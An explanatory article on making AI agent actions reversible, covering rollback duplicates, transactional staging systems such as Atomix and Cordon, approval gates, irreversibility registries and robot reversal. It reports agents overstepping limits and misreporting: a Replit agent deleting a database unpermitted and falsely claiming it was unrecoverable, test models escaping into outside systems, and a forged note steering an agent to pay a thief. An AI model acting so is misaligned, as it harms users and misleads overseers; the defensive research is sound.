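Banks and other services have a standard protection against repeated requests. Each request carries a unique reference, and the service ignores a second request with the same reference. *ACRFence* explains why this fails with agents. An ordinary program can resend a request with its original reference, but a language model writes the request afresh and may invent a new reference, so the bank treats it as a second valid payment. In the paper's example, an agent that was meant to pay someone $500 pays $1,000, and nothing in the bank's records looks wrong.

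The researchers tested this with a simulated bank and an agent built on Claude Code, a coding assistant, running an open model called Qwen3-32B. The agent repeated the payment in all 10 trials in which the software restored it to a checkpoint, and in none of the 10 without a restoration. They also surveyed 12 frameworks for building agents and found user reports of related problems in all of them, such as duplicate emails and charges. None of the frameworks ensured that a tool call took effect exactly once.

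Restoring an agent can also bring back permissions it has already used. Suppose a manager gives the agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. The agent uses it, and someone then rolls the agent back to the moment before. The approval is in the agent's context again and seems unused. In the tests, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted it again both times, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt. Keeping such a list is a fairly simple fix, and it works because rolling back the agent doesn't change the list.

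The defence proposed in *ACRFence* extends this idea to all irreversible tool calls. A program between the agent and its tools keeps a log that survives any rollback. After a restoration, a small language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and looking at what the call is meant to achieve. Three outcomes are possible:

- If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, the program returns the old result without running the call.
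- If it differs in a way that matters, such as the recipient, the program blocks it until someone explicitly chooses to start a new course of action.
- If it reuses an approval that the agent has already spent, the program warns the agent before it makes the call.

The researchers had not yet built the system, so nobody knows how accurate the comparisons would be. Mistakes in either direction could cause problems. If S sent two genuine invoices for 4,000, the program might mistake the second payment for a repeat and give the agent the receipt for the first. S would not receive the second payment, although the agent's records would show both as complete. For simple cases, the company might do better to have its ordinary software build the reference from the invoice number. A repeated payment for the same invoice would then carry the same reference, however the model worded its request.

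### Keeping the lesson

An agent that remembers nothing after a rollback may also repeat the mistake that made the rollback necessary. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* describes a system that restores the agent's environment and recent context but keeps a memory outside the checkpoint. This memory holds the goal, general facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed, but no claims about the current state.

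The system saves a checkpoint before every action. A language model reviews the agent's progress from time to time, or when the agent asks for a review. If it decides on a rollback, it first narrows down the part of the run where things went wrong, from step *l* to step *u*. It then tries to choose the checkpoint

*r* = max {*i* : *l* ≤ *i* ≤ *u*, and restoring checkpoint *i* removes the obstacle},

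which is the latest one from which the task can still succeed. Suppose an agent discovers at step 9 that it can't finish a report, because at step 4 it overwrote a spreadsheet that it needs. Checkpoint 4, saved just before the overwriting, is the right choice. It keeps the work from steps 1 to 3. It also discards steps 5 to 8, even if some of them had nothing to do with the spreadsheet, so this is not selective undo.

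The researchers tested the system on household tasks in a text-based simulation, simulated science experiments, and general questions that require tools. Its average success rate was 3 to 7 percentage points higher than the best alternative's with each of three language models. The researchers also measured what each part of the system contributed on the simulated science experiments, with an agent that used DeepSeek-V3, now an old model.

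| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agent without any recovery system | 67.9% |
| Rollback without the lesson | 69.4% |
| The lesson without rollback | 70.5% |
| Both | 76.8% |

Repairing the environment or giving the agent a lesson helped only slightly on its own, while doing both added almost 9 points. This fits the idea behind the design, since the repair undoes existing damage and the lesson helps the agent avoid causing it again.

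Rolling back more often did not improve results. With reviews at fixed intervals, the system rolled back more often but completed only 69.0 per cent of the tasks. GA-Rollback, an older method, rolled back about three times per task and completed 53.5 per cent, well below the agent with no recovery system. A badly chosen rollback discards good work, and the agent then uses its limited steps to redo it.

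These environments also made actions unusually easy to undo. The researchers could return the simulations to an earlier state, and for the general questions they restored the files in the agent's workspace. None of the tasks required the agent to take back a payment or a message.

### The Replit case

People can use a good checkpoint only if they know it exists. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, wrote on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted a database without permission. As mentioned earlier, the agent wrongly said that nobody could restore the data. Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis told IT Brew that the company's checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had hallucinated the claim.

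Replit responded by making the agent search the company's documentation before answering such questions. That should help, but documentation describes what a product can do in general, so it won't show whether a particular database has a recent, working checkpoint. The harness could look up the available checkpoints and list them for the agent, and an operator could try one on a separate copy of the database before relying on it.

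Agents also make the opposite mistake, as when the agent described earlier reported that a secret was gone while the email containing it was still on the server. Such claims can lead people to stop looking for damage. People can also cause further damage if they wrongly believe that recovery is impossible. If Lemkin had believed his agent and started to rebuild the database by hand, restoring the checkpoint afterwards could have erased his new entries.

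## Can effects be held back until they have been checked?

Software around an agent can let it finish a piece of work before any of it takes effect. The agent changes files and records in a separate copy, or in a form that the software can reverse. It prepares emails and payments without sending them, and these are called staged effects. When the agent has finished, everything is checked together. The software then either commits, which makes the changes permanent and releases the staged effects, or aborts, which discards the work.

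### The output commit problem

Engineers met a simpler version of this problem decades ago in distributed systems, where several computers work together by exchanging messages. After a crash, such a system can return to a checkpoint and continue, but this doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. Suppose a cash machine pays out 100 and crashes before anything has recorded the withdrawal. When it restarts from its last checkpoint, the customer has the money but the account still shows the old balance.

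The output commit problem is deciding when a system can safely send something to the outside world. The usual solution is to hold the output until the system has saved enough information to recover the state that produced it. Business software often uses a version of this called a transactional outbox. A program saves an outgoing message in its database together with the change that caused it, and a second program sends it later.

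Besides saving an agent's state safely, someone or something has to check whether the agent's actions are right. The invoice company could have kept a perfect record of the office agent's state just before the agent paid the thief, and the payment would still have been wrong.

### Atomix

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a program that sits between agents and their tools and groups related tool calls into transactions. It treats each call according to a label that a developer has given the tool:

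- Reversible calls, such as a refundable hotel booking, run at once. If the transaction aborts, Atomix runs a compensation.
- Bufferable calls, such as writing a local file, wait until the transaction commits.
- Irreversible calls, such as sending an email, also wait. The agent receives a notice that the call is in a queue.

While the agent works, Atomix records everything the transaction reads or changes. Once all the transaction's calls have returned, the software that coordinates the agents seals it. Any later attempt to add to the transaction makes it abort. A sealed transaction still has to wait until no earlier work can affect the same resources.

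To check this, Atomix gives each transaction *T* a number *e* that marks its place in the order. Each resource *r*, such as a supplier's record, has a frontier *F*(*r*). The coordinating software may raise *F*(*r*) to *e* only when every transaction with a lower number that touches *r* has finished. If *R*(*T*) is the set of resources that *T* has read or may change, *T* can commit when

*F*(*r*) ≥ *e* for every *r* in *R*(*T*).

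Suppose transaction 7 is correcting S's account number while transaction 8 prepares a payment to S. Transaction 8 has read S's record, so the payment waits until transaction 7 finishes. If the account number has changed by then, Atomix aborts transaction 8 and reruns it with the new number. A transaction that uses only T's record doesn't have to wait.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on simulated retail customer service with a GPT-4.1 agent. When they made 30 per cent of tool calls fail, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (without duplicated or leftover effects) with Atomix and 16 with checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow and runs it again. It completed no more than two cleanly with any of the six other methods, including compensation alone. A larger comparison with 114 runs and fewer faults also found no significant difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay.

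A test with email showed a clearer difference between the two. In 500 trials, the researchers ran workflows that prepared an email and then went wrong for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or a rejected plan. None of these workflows should have sent the email.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the failure | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
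| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of trials where sending was correct. Two older methods also sent no wrong emails, but they needed 50 and 30 lines of code to handle the email tool, while Atomix needed 17.

Atomix also prevented agents from making conflicting changes to the same order. In a test with four agents, it allowed no conflicts, compared with about five per run without protection. Locking the whole workflow also prevented every conflict but made agents wait 112 milliseconds on average. In a test that combined conflicts, faults and emails, 84 per cent of runs were clean with Atomix at the lower fault rate, and three older methods came within five percentage points of that. The case for Atomix is therefore that it does several jobs with little extra code, although it doesn't clearly beat the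 best older method at each one. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote all the competing versions themselves, so the results may not carry over to commercial products.

Atomix alone would not have stopped the forged note. The agent's calls all succeeded and no other agent interfered, so Atomix would have released the payment and the email at the end of the transaction. Developers can add a check just before the commit, but they have to supply the rules.

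### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes that check part of the system. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a computer outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on duty. Each step is normal, and the danger is visible only when someone follows the key from the logs through the summary to the message.

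Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction. It applies file changes to a "shadow" copy that the agent can read but nobody else can see, and it puts outside actions in an outbox. It also records lineage, which is a dependency graph of what the agent read, produced and prepared. In simplified notation, its rule is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*; *I*, *A*, *P*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*).

*T* may commit only if it is valid under the user's current intent *I*, the agent's authority *A* and the organisation's policy *P*, all outside effects *E* are still in the outbox, and all local changes *W* are still reversible. For example, information derived from a secret may not reach an unauthorised recipient, even if the agent has reworded it. The agent also may not make a sensitive local change on the basis of untrusted material without approval under the rules. Each approval covers only one action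 and one destination, for a limited time.

Cordon was tested on 45 workflows that led to harmful effects such as leaked secrets and mass deletions, using an agent that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45, and Cordon prevented it every time. Versions of existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped it in 14, detected it only afterwards in 5 and missed it in 26.

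However, Chen and colleagues tested nine kinds of existing defence separately, on five workflows each. A company that combined several might stop more than 14. They also designed the workflows around risks that Cordon can check for, which makes its perfect score less surprising. On ordinary tasks, the agent's success rate was 90.0 per cent with Cordon and 87.5 per cent without it on one benchmark, and 100 per cent either way on another. This suggests Cordon rarely blocked legitimate work, although the researchers used only subsets of both benchmarks.

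Discarding a shadow copy was also more reliable than cleaning up real files. In 15 trials based on five failed tasks, the agent could always continue correctly after Cordon discarded the bad work. It never could after an ordinary Git restoration, because Git left untracked new files in place. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 of the 15 trials and failed on a task where the agent had changed file permissions.

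A shadow copy also prevents people from building on a bad change, since they can't see it. But they may edit the original file in the meantime, so a commit needs the same guard against erasing their edits as an undo does.

Checking work before committing it can make an agent more accurate as well. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that keeps a step only if it passes a check, and otherwise discards it and tries again. On 104 tasks, the agent scored 74.6 per cent, compared with 64.0 per cent for Claude Code running the same language model, Qwen3.5. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the advantage shrank to about 3 points and the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61.

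The two agents differed in several ways, so a narrower experiment gives better evidence about holding work back. When Sun and colleagues let failed steps into the agent's files and memory in one of the six subject areas, the agent's score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 per cent. Their tests covered files and analysis, not emails or payments.

### Staging the payment and the contract

In the invoice example, a system like Cordon would have changed S's account number only in a shadow copy. The payment in step 4 and the email in step 6 would have gone into the outbox.

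The check would then have followed the arrows back from both the payment and the email. The payment amount came from S's genuine invoice, but the account number came from the forged note, and nobody with authority to change accounts had approved it. The email contained a confidential contract, and the instruction to send it came from the same note. If the lineage recorded these connections, the check could reject both effects. The company would still have its 4,000, and the outsider would never have received the contract. The agent could then pay S at the true account.

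The company would also have to decide how much work to put in each transaction. If the whole afternoon's work were one transaction, an abort would cancel the correct payment to T and restore the old names of the reports. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping only effects that must succeed or fail together. The change to S's account and the payment to S could form one transaction, with the payment to T in another and the email in a third.

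The summary in step 7 depends on both payments. If the agent wrote it as soon as the payments entered the queue, it would report 5,500 as paid when no money had left the bank. The agent should wait for the final results or list the payments as pending.

This protection relies on the same kind of graph as a repair, so a missing arrow could let a bad payment through. An extra arrow is less serious here than in a repair because it delays a sound payment instead of reversing it.

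### Choosing which actions to hold

Holding back every effect would make an agent slow, so developers need a way to choose which ones to hold. *Parallax* lets local changes go ahead but saves a snapshot before the agent overwrites or deletes a file, changes a configuration or writes to a database. Snapshots can't recall a sent email, so the design calls for human approval before irreversible external actions. If nobody answers within five minutes, the system refuses the action by default.

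*Parallax* also checks every proposed action in a separate process that the agent can't alter. Its default settings blocked 98.9 per cent of 280 test attacks, but that figure doesn't measure how well its snapshots reverse bad actions.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead search for a way to undo an action before allowing it. Their system uses a handwritten catalogue of tools and their possible inverses or compensations. It works backwards from the proposed action and looks for a sequence *π* of steps that would undo it. If φ(*u*) is the score of step *u*, the score of the sequence is that of its weakest step:

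φ(*π*) = min {φ(*u*) : *u* in *π*}.

The score of a compensation is *w*(1 − *l*), where *w* is the cataloguer's confidence in it and *l* is the share of value that it fails to recover. POLAR blocks an action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855, so the action would go ahead. With a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block the action.

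Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six language models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. It improved the average score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. It helped most with weaker models on airline tasks, and it often lowered scores in retail. With gpt-oss-120B, the average retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want even though nobody can cleanly undo them.

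Even the airline gains may not come from the search. The airline catalogue contained no exact inverses, so when the researchers allowed only those, POLAR blocked nearly every change. Qwen3-8B, the only model in this test, still scored 0.087 higher, about the same as its 0.080 gain with the full catalogue. POLAR also never ran the sequences it found, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate that uses their classes of reversibility to decide when to ask a person for approval. Once an agent has read any data, the gate treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the gate to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, and counted the times it would have required approval. They compared it with a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes.

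| | Read/write rule | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack actions covered | 18 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs | 1,895 | 1,904 |

The gate covered 11 more attack actions than the simpler rule and made only nine more requests. All of that extra coverage depends on treating a web read as a possible leak, since an agent can put secret information in the address it requests. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web reads as ordinary reads, the gate covered 18 attack actions, the same as the simpler rule. The comparison also includes only 29 of the 47 runs in which attacks succeeded, because the researchers could not connect the rest to a particular action.

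The replay didn't run any agent again with the gate in place, so it doesn't show that the gate would have prevented the attacks. A person might have approved the harmful action, or the agent might have tried another way after a refusal. The gate and the read/write rule would also both have interrupted most harmless work. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval under the gate, and 118 under the read/write rule.

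### When the agent needs an answer

Some tasks can't continue until an outside service replies. If the office agent emails S to ask whether its bank account has changed, it can't finish the payment while the question is still in the outbox. Reading a web page causes the same problem. The request may leak information, but the agent needs the page before it can choose its next step.

Atomix runs reversible bookings immediately, partly so that the agent receives a real confirmation and can plan around it. However, the hotel also sees the booking before the commit and may charge a fee if the agent cancels. Some services offer a better arrangement, letting customers place a temporary hold and later confirm or cancel it.

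Where no such hold exists, the company can divide the task into two transactions. It could check and release the question to S in the first, then start the second when the answer arrives. The check on the question would have to be sufficient on its own, because aborting the second transaction can't retrieve an email that the first one released.

### The cost of waiting

Delay can be harmful even when the agent has acted correctly, because a payment may become late or a price may change. In Atomix, an agent that stops responding can also delay others that use the same resource until the coordinating software stops waiting for it.

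Let *h* be the cost of holding an action, *p* the probability that it is harmful, *q* the probability that the check catches it if so, and *d* the damage it would do. Ignoring false alarms, holding the action is worthwhile when

*pqd* > *h*.

If holding a payment costs 2 on average, a bad payment loses 4,000 and the check catches half of the bad ones, holding saves money on average when more than 1 payment in 1,000 is bad. The company could therefore hold the first payment to a new account but immediately release routine payments to accounts it has used for years.

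Chen and colleagues found that when a person approved every risky action, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. When Cordon rejected every risky action, tasks took 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped early. Every task in this comparison was risky, so the figures don't predict the delay in ordinary work.

### Careless approval

A staged payment gives a person time to notice a mistake, but the person may approve it without looking. Frequent requests make this more likely, and an attacker could send many harmless requests before a harmful one. *Parallax* limits how often the system may ask, partly to prevent this. Waghmare and Sufi say their study doesn't show whether people would approve the right actions.

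The contents of the request probably matter as well. "Pay S 4,000?" would look correct to an accountant who had seen the genuine invoice. If the request also included the fact that S's account number had changed that afternoon, and the note the new number came from, the accountant would have a reason to telephone S. Cordon's lineage could supply this information, though Chen and colleagues tested fixed approval policies, not people's judgement.

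### Effects that escape

Staging works only if the software recognises an outside effect before it happens. In the Atomix tests, one wrong label on the email tool let most of the unwanted emails out. Such mistakes could be common in practice, given how often Sufi's ratings disagreed with the registry's labels. They can also be hard to spot. For example, a calendar tool that seems to change only a private record can also email everyone invited to a meeting.

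A cautious system treats unfamiliar tools as irreversible until someone has examined them. Cordon either rejects calls whose effects it can't identify or records that they crossed its boundary. The record helps an investigator but doesn't hold the effects back. Neither Cordon nor Atomix can stage an action that reaches the outside world by a route they don't control.

Even a correctly staged effect can go wrong during its release. If a transaction contains a payment and an email, the bank may accept the payment before the mail server rejects the email. Atomix can retry the email and report what happened, but it can't make the two succeed or fail together unless both services support a shared commit procedure.

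A crash during release brings back the output commit problem, because the software may be unable to determine whether it has already sent the payment. Cordon resends an effect only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't go through, and otherwise leaves the case for audit or compensation.

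## What cannot be undone?

When a wrong effect gets past every check, some of the damage may be permanent. A single mistake usually has both reversible and irreversible parts. In the invoice example, the company can restore S's account number exactly and may recover some of the 4,000, but it can't make the outsider forget S's contract or get back the hours its staff spend on the phone to the bank.

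### What is left after each kind of harm

| Effect | What someone can restore | What remains | Remedy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Sometimes health, through treatment | Pain, lasting disability or death | Medical care, damages |
| Destroyed object | Its function, through repair or replacement | The loss of that particular object | A new one, or its value in money |
| Consumed materials | The stock, by buying more | Waste and the cost of the material | Reuse of scrap, a claim for the cost |
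| Disclosed information | Access rights and passwords | Copies, and what readers remember | Warnings, legal action against misuse |
| Settled payment | The same sum, if someone returns it | Any shortfall, and fees | A recall, a refund, a claim against the recipient |
| Lost time | Nothing, although someone may extend a deadline | The delay and its consequences | Waived late fees, payment for extra work |
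| Decisions made in reliance | The record that people relied on | Whatever they did because of it | Corrections, compensation |

A robot arm that has hit a worker can move back along the same path, but the worker will still be hurt. Courts award money for injuries, but few people would say the money makes up for a lost hand. Whether compensation is adequate is partly a moral question, so no technical test can settle it.

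Damage to objects and materials is easier to undo if one is as good as another. If an agent sends a workshop the wrong dimensions and the workshop cuts 20 steel plates too short, the company can buy more steel, but it couldn't buy another prototype if the workshop ruined the only one.

Whether a disclosure can be undone depends largely on whether the owner can change the leaked information. An owner can make a leaked password useless by replacing it before anyone uses it. S can't do the same with its contract prices, because they stay true after a competitor has read them.

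Money is unusual in that a returned 4,000 is as good as the original. But once a payment has settled, meaning the banks have completed the transfer, the company usually depends on the recipient, a bank or a court to get the money back. Even if the company pays S interest for receiving its money three weeks late, S may already have missed payroll.

Reliance is probably the easiest of these effects to overlook. Suppose a manager reads in the agent's summary that S has been paid and tells S by telephone, and S then orders materials on credit. Correcting the summary doesn't cancel S's order. A dependency graph could list who opened the summary, but it would not usually record what they decided afterwards, so someone has to ask them.

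### Test incidents in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had reached systems outside it, according to *Agentic AI needs an undo button*, an opinion article in The Business Times. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, misconfigured test environments had given the models internet access.

Shutting down a test doesn't undo its effects on other people's computers. If an agent had published a harmful program, for example, deleting it would prevent new downloads but wouldn't repair computers that had already run it. The owner of each computer would have to find out what the program did there and repair any damage. Whoever ran the test could warn only the owners they could identify.

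In OpenAI's case, the models reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI could stop its agents and rebuild its own test servers, but Hugging Face had to check and repair its own systems.

When an agent reads private data, the disclosure is in one way easier to reverse than if a person had read it, because the agent's operator can delete its context, memory and logs. However, the owner of the data has to trust the operator to delete every copy. Investigators may also need the logs to establish what the agent read, so deleting them too early would destroy evidence.

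### How many tools have irreversible effects?

The registry that Waghmare and Sufi compiled gives a rough idea. It labels 333 of its 536 tools as having no outside effects. The other 203 divide as follows:

- 31 restorable
- 18 compensable
- 39 hard to recover
- 115 irreversible

Of the tools that have effects, 57 per cent are irreversible. The share of agents' actions that are irreversible may differ, because the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it. The registry also labels each tool by its broadest possible effect by default, so a tool that can both correct a typing error and erase a whole table gets the label for erasure unless a more specific rule covers the correction.

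The registry's labels may still be too lenient, despite these cautious features. Sufi's AI-assisted review matched only 75 of 148 labels, and most of his other ratings were more severe. The registry labelled 34 of the 150 sampled tools irreversible, while Sufi rated 65 of 148 irreversible. He left the other two, both payment tools, unrated because he had too little evidence about how they worked. The AI system that proposed most of the ratings also made mistakes. For example, it suggested that a browser search tool had no effects, overlooking an option that saves the results to a file.

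Tool makers also provide hints about what their tools do. The Model Context Protocol, for instance, lets them mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi found usable hints for 98 of the 115 tools that the registry lists as irreversible. For 10 of these, the hints implied that the tool had no effect. If the registry is right about those 10, software that relied on the hints could let an agent take an irreversible action without anyone's approval.

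### When the chance to undo runs out

An action that is reversible today may not be next week. A bank has a much better chance of recalling a payment while the money is still in the recipient's account. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup only until the storage system erases the copy at the end of its retention period. Waghmare and Sufi's registry has an optional field for the time limit on an undo, but they did not test what happens when a saved copy expires.

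Recovery may need several things at once, each with its own time limit. If *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and so on are those limits, measured from the original action, the repair is possible only if

*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>repair</sub> < min(*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>, …),

where the left side adds up the time it takes to notice the mistake, decide to reverse it and carry out the repair. Suppose the company keeps backups for 30 days, but the only program that can read them will be shut down in 10. The company then has 10 days.

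Time limits matter most when mistakes take a long time to discover. Suppose the company discovers them after 10 days on average, with the same chance of discovery at every moment. The share still undiscovered after *w* days is then e<sup>−*w*/10</sup>, so the company would discover about 5 per cent of mistakes too late to use a 30-day backup. If thieves typically empty an account within a day, it would discover about 90 per cent of fraudulent payments too late to recover the money. Keeping backups for longer would not help with those payments, but checking each day's payments the same evening might.

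The time limit for undoing an action is not always fixed. If the agent posts S's prices on a public web page, the company can remove the page without harm until the first outsider reads it, which may take a minute or a month. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, exact restoration requires that no outsider has seen the change, so the correct label for the action can change without the agent or the company doing anything, and the company might never find out when it changed.

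### Can the earlier state be reached again?

With a file, the company can write the old version back. A machine has to get back to the earlier state by taking further actions, and sometimes no sequence of actions leads there. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and penalties, have turned this idea into a measure. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

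*R*(*x*; *y*) = max<sub>*π*</sub> E[*γ*<sup>*N*</sup>].

*π* is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), *N* is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *y*, E is the average over chance events, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes long routes count for less. If *γ* is 0.9 and a robot can always return a pallet to its old place in five steps, the reachability is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 0.59. If the robot has smashed a vase, the reachability of the unbroken state is zero. When *γ* is 1, the length of the route doesn't matter, and *R* is the best chance of ever getting back under any policy.

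To discourage needless damage, Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from an agent's reward when its actions move the environment away from a baseline state. They didn't want to forbid all irreversible actions, because some tasks require them, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a penalty, a large enough reward can justify breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds doesn't justify breaking a vase in the agent's path.

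The simplest penalty is 1 − *R*, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. Once it has broken one vase, the penalty is already at its maximum, so breaking another hundred costs nothing more. Relative reachability instead counts how many possible states the agent has cut off. If *s* is the current state, *b* is the baseline and *n* is the number of possible states, the penalty is

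*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*y*</sub> max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0).

A room with three vases, each either whole or broken, has eight possible states. With *γ* at 1, all eight are reachable while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase leaves four states reachable, breaking two leaves two, and breaking three leaves one. The penalties are therefore 4/8, 6/8 and 7/8. This is an improvement, but the penalties are far from proportional to the damage. In a room with a hundred vases, the penalty would be 0.5 for breaking one and just under 1 for breaking all of them. The measure also gives every state the same weight, so the penalty for breaking a valuable vase is the same as for a cheap one.

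The choice of baseline also causes problems. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one test, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. An agent that had earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

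Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step and looking ahead for delayed damage. In small simulated worlds, relative reachability with this baseline avoided the sushi and vase errors and was sensitive to the amount of damage. Restoring a checkpoint after people have done later work is similar to taking the sushi off the belt, because it treats every change since the start as damage.

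Whether an agent can return to an earlier state also depends on how the state is described. Deleting a sent email restores the earlier state if the description covers only the company's mailbox, but nothing the agent does can restore it if the description includes what the recipient knows.

Krakovna and colleagues' formula is also hard to calculate outside a small simulation, because it requires knowing what every action could lead to. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), the agent learns this by practice. It learns one policy for doing a task and another for returning to the start. Before each action, the software checks the return policy's estimate of how well it could get back afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the software blocks the action and the return policy takes over.

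The estimates are poor at first, so the agent sometimes gets stuck and a person would have to reset it. Eysenbach and colleagues treat a state as irreversible after the return policy has failed a set number of times. This test is practical, but repeated failure doesn't prove that return is impossible, since a better policy or a person with tools might restore the earlier state.

In a small grid world, a stricter limit on the estimates cut the number of these resets by 78 per cent. In a puck-pushing task, the agent needed half as many resets as an ordinary agent to do as well. In another task, where a simulated cheetah could run off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and finished with a higher reward. All of the tests were simulated.

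### Robots that run their work backwards

*Modelling reversible execution of robotic assembly* (Laursen, Ellekilde and Schultz, 2018) describes a programming language that lets an industrial robot recover from a mistake as a person often would, by taking the assembly apart as far as the mistake and starting again from there. Many robots can already step backwards through a program, mainly to help programmers find faults. But the commercial controllers only run the same commands in the opposite order, as *Towards Error Handling in a DSL for Robot Assembly Tasks* (Laursen, Buch and colleagues, 2014) explains. If a program turns on the power to a gripper and then opens it, the reversed program would try to open the gripper before it had any power.

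The newer language gives each command an inverse, which the software works out for some commands and the programmer has to write for others. Lanese, Schultz and Ulidowski (2021), in *Reversible Execution for Robustness in Embodied AI and Industrial Robots*, give the example of pushing. A robot can't undo a push by reversing its own movement, because it has to grip the object before it can pull it back. The thesis *A Software Structure for Control and Monitoring of Flexible Automation* adds the example of a nail, which a robot can drive in and pull out, but with quite different movements.

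| Assembly step | Can the robot reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Carrying an object to a new place | Yes, by moving it back |
| Inserting a screw or bolt | Yes, by unscrewing it |
| Pushing an object | Yes, but it has to grip and pull |
| Driving in a nail | Yes, but with different instructions |
| Taking a part from a feeder | Not always, because it may be unable to put the part back |
| Clicking two parts together | Not always |
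| Bending an object out of shape | Usually not |
| Cutting, welding or painting | No |

Lanese and colleagues cite a study of 13 industrial cases in which about 76 per cent of the operations were reversible, many of them only by a different physical action. Full disassembly into loose parts could still often be impossible. If each step had an independent 76 per cent chance of being reversible, a robot could reverse the last two steps in 58 per cent of cases, but all the steps of a ten-step assembly in only 6 per cent. Real steps aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that reversal is more useful for fixing a recent error than for dismantling a finished product.

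A later step can also make an earlier one irreversible. A robot can take a battery back out of a case, but not after welding the case shut. *FORGE* (2026) gives AI models the related problem of writing programs to repair faulty assemblies of interlocking parts. This is a form of selective undo in which the dependency graph describes how the parts hold one another in place. Each program has to respect those dependencies, disturb no more parts than necessary, and produce an assembly that a checker confirms is correct.

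Laursen, Ellekilde and Schultz tested their language on a real robot, which assembled 100 copies of each of two industrial products. It made 22 errors and corrected 18 of them by going back a few steps and trying again. A second attempt can succeed because the same commands can give different results when position and grip vary slightly. In separate trials, the robot took finished products apart several times without an error.

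Some of these corrections did not strictly restore the earlier state. When the robot dropped a tube, it went back through the program to the point where it took a tube from the feeder, and picked up a new one. The old tube stayed where it had fallen. This is acceptable for a cheap part but would not be for a patient's tissue sample.

Two of the errors the robot could not correct show other limits. In one, an air hose caught on the platform and pulled the gripper out of line. In the other, a screw went in at an angle and shifted a bracket. Removing the screw might have helped, but the robot could not detect that the bracket had moved. Undoing a physical action therefore requires sensors as well as inverse movements, much as undoing a digital one requires logs.

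Newer methods reduce the programming involved. In *Learning Forward & Reverse Skills from a Single Unfinished Demonstration*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) taught a robot tasks such as inserting a battery and opening a lock from one human demonstration. Their software breaks the part of the task where objects touch into simple sliding and turning movements, which the robot can perform in reverse order and in the opposite direction. The demonstration must include at least the beginning of every important movement, because the software can extend a movement but can't add a missing one.

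### An undo that exists only in a simulator

An agent can do much better if it can jump back to the previous moment. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) gave this ability to agents trained by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring. If an action's result looks much worse than expected, the simulator puts the agent back where it was. The agent also receives a penalty for actions it has seldom managed to reverse.

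They used two standard simulations. In one, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and loses 100 points whenever it falls. In the other, it drives a taxi and loses 10 points whenever it tries to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place. Each agent played 100,000 rounds.

| Average per round | Plain Q-learning | With rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from the cliff | 2.21 | 0.004 |
| Cliff score | −400 | −180 |
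| Illegal pick-ups and drop-offs | 110 | 0.07 |
| Taxi score | −1,653 | −567 |

Falls and illegal actions both dropped by more than 99 per cent, and the scores improved by 55 and 66 per cent. Nearly all of these gains came from the rollback. Agents with rollback alone did slightly better than those with the full method, while agents with only the penalty for hard-to-reverse actions did a little worse than plain Q-learning.

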